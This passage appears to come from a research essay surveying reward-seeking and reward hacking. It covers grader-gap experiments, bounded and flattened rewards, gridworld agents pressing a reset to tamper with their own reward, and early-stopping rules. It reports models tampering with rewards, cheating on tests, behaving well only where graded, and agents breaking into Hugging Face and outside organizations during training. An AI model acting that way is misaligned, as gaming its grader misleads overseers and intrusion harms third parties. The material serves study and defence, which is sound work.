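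Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the category of reward-seekers is too narrow. A classic reward-seeker wants a high reward in the current episode, but some similar motives are at least as plausible and carry different risks. An interlock would face the same difficulty with all of these systems, because none of them provides a forecast of reward that the interlock could read.

The dispute is about motive. An agent that edits the tests from which its reward comes is tampering, whatever it wants.

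### Evidence from language models

Denison and colleagues found in 2024 that language models trained in environments they could game can go on to tamper with their own reward, as summarized in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026). Later models cheat without such training, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings show what models do when they have the opportunity, but it is harder to find out whether training has changed what they are disposed to do.

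Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI have tried to measure reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking if its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. In one example, a model late in training was asked for a random odd number, and stray text next to the request described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should produce an even number and answered 4.

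Models can discount claims in a prompt, so the researchers changed the beliefs by further training. They wrote artificial news articles, papers and textbooks, and trained two copies of a model on opposite versions. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then did the same coding tasks.

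The grader gap is the difference between the two copies in how often they choose a given style. If the first copy writes list comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 60 points in the grader's favor. A model that followed its developers would have a negative gap. Both copies have the same tasks and opportunities, so the gap comes from what they believe and whom they side with.

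The researchers applied this to several stages of an o3 training run that focused on capability and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from the early stages to the late ones. When they instead set users, developers and a fictional law against each other, the gaps stayed small. The pattern also appeared in a test of honesty, in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needs to finish the task. The late version's decision to keep its promise depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early version's did.

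Training a model to exploit its rewards also had a large effect. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained this way had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Kimi K2.5 changed much less, which is consistent with Redwood's view that it had learned the behavior less strongly.

Højmark and colleagues distinguish reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model may have learned to hack its reward by skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about its grader. Another may constantly reason about its grader and behave well because it predicts that the grader rewards good behavior. The second model would score well on a safety evaluation but might act differently where it expected no grading. Training it against bad behavior might only train it to predict more accurately what earns reward. Engineers who select models for good evaluation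 results could therefore face the same problem as those who restart a halted agent until one version runs.

The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to reward, which gives less reason to expect that trained agents will ignore it. It does not settle the argument over Turner's essay, because its definition covers both a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. The results also come from copies that the researchers had altered with artificial documents, and the o3 versions were unfinished models.

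### Bounded rewards

Developers cannot put a limit on a planned utility that their models do not compute, but they can limit the reward that they use in training. Fu and colleagues began with ceilings of the same form as Holtman's reward cap, such as min(r, 5), where r is the score from a reward model. Lower ceilings reduced reward hacking. Their own method compares the score with r_ref, the score of a reference answer to the same prompt, and applies a function that flattens out toward 1:

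R = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref)).

An answer as good as the reference earns a reward of 0.5. One that scores 5 points higher than the reference earns 0.993, and one that scores 100 points higher earns less than 0.01 more than that. So the model has a strong incentive to improve at first and almost none to pursue extreme scores.

The researchers trained a small language model, Gemma2-2B, with several versions of the reward. They then used a second model to estimate how often Gemma2-2B's answers were better than those it gave before reinforcement learning, adjusting for length. An unchanged model would score 50%.

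| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average | 0.0% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Flattened score, compared with a reference | 70.8% |

With the raw score, the reward kept rising while the answers became worse. Clipping also puts a ceiling on the reward but did not help, likely because the ceiling rose as the model raised its average score. Factory owners who raise the threshold each time U_p approaches it have the same problem.

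The benefit depended on the model and the task. Training with the raw score also went badly wrong for Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, but Qwen3-4B-Base improved steadily with or without the flattened reward. The method did little to improve the best version a model reached during training. All the tests used dialogue, and Fu and colleagues leave reasoning tasks to later work.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) gives the trained model a bonus only when a reference model assigns its response a likelihood between a lower and an upper limit. Without the upper limit, quality fell from 3.98 to 3.51 and responses became much longer. Without the lower limit, the trained model satisfied far more of the constraints in its instructions, but quality fell to 2.16.

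A bounded reward can still fail when the agent has an easy way to tamper. Metoyer tested this in a gridworld where an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Reaching the goal earns almost 1 if the agent is quick. The agent also has three artificial needs: to see new places, pick things up and open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows over time, and the agent earns reward for reducing D, the sum of their squares. Over an episode of T steps, this part of the reward adds up to

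(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D₍T−1₎ − D₍T₎) = D₀ − D₍T₎ ≤ 3 × 0.5² = 0.75,

because the terms in the middle cancel and D is never negative. Metoyer then added an action that resets all three needs to zero. An agent that does nothing but tamper can earn no more than 0.75 in total. In every layout that Metoyer checked, an agent could earn more by reaching the goal.

Agents trained with PPO solved the task in 71 of 80 runs when the tampering action was unavailable and in 2 of 80 when it was available. In a second gridworld, the figures were 20 of 20 and 0 of 20. The reward function did not favor these failures. An ideal planner would press the reset once or twice and still go to the goal, but the learning algorithm never found that policy. With a penalty of 0.1 per press, the agents solved the task in every run. With a penalty of 0.01, they solved it in only 3 of 20.

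The usual argument for reward caps depends on the agent correctly comparing the rewards available to it. These agents accepted less reward than honest work would have given them, so a cap, even one on total reward, would not have stopped them. In one setting, an honest solution earned a reward of at least 1.4, almost twice the maximum for a failed run.

Language-model agents behave similarly in text versions of such gridworlds. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) found that reinforcement learning did not correct the agents' reward hacking. As Metoyer recounts, the agents became locked into locally rewarding strategies before they discovered safer ones. Encouraging more random behavior either had no effect or made training unstable.

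### Stopping training early

Developers can also end training before a model learns to exploit its reward. In 2022, Gao and colleagues trained language models against an imperfect reward model while tracking a second, "gold standard" reward. The gold standard reward rose, peaked and then fell, although the fall was gentler with larger reward models and more data.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same pattern outside language. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. They generated gridworlds, trees and random environments, gave each a true reward and a set of imperfect substitutes, and optimized the substitutes with increasing strength. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. They derived a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall, but following it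 lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average. In the other four-fifths of the experiments, where there was no such fall, stopping early could only reduce performance.

Recent methods are meant to stop only the runs that need it. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a reward-hacking detector to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B, and the resulting model did substantially better than one trained without the detector. The flattened reward of Fu and colleagues gives a simpler signal. Its curve levels off while the answers are still good, so a developer can stop training then, without repeated outside evaluations.

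*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposed a rule for companies that run many training jobs on shared computers. The rule stops a job when its score on an outside evaluation falls twice in a row, and the system keeps the best version so far. In simulations where most jobs used human feedback, 98% of the jobs that the rule stopped were exploiting their reward, and it wrongly stopped 1.5% of healthy jobs. Stopping every job at a fixed point wrongly ended 64.5% of healthy jobs. The rule depended on frequent testing, and it saved less than 1% of the planned computation when jobs were evaluated only after every 30% of training.

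These results come from a simulator whose training curves were designed by hand, with a clear peak and decline in every run that went wrong. Real runs may be less tidy. But the results illustrate why the choice of signal matters, because in the failing runs the reward model's score kept rising and only the outside evaluation showed that quality had dropped.

Another method adjusts the reward while training continues. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one model to find exploits and a second to detect them from the reward model's internal activations. The second model then withholds reward from suspicious answers.

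All of these methods limit training. None of them halts a trained agent because of a plan it has formed, so their results are not evidence that Holtman's interlock works. They might reduce the number of agents that tend to tamper, but a bounded reward or an early stop has no further effect once the model is in use.

Two companies have also paused some of their training because of what their models had already done, not because of a forecast of reward. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a two-week pause in part of the company's reinforcement learning after its agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in the company's higher-risk training environments after its models breached outside organizations during tests.
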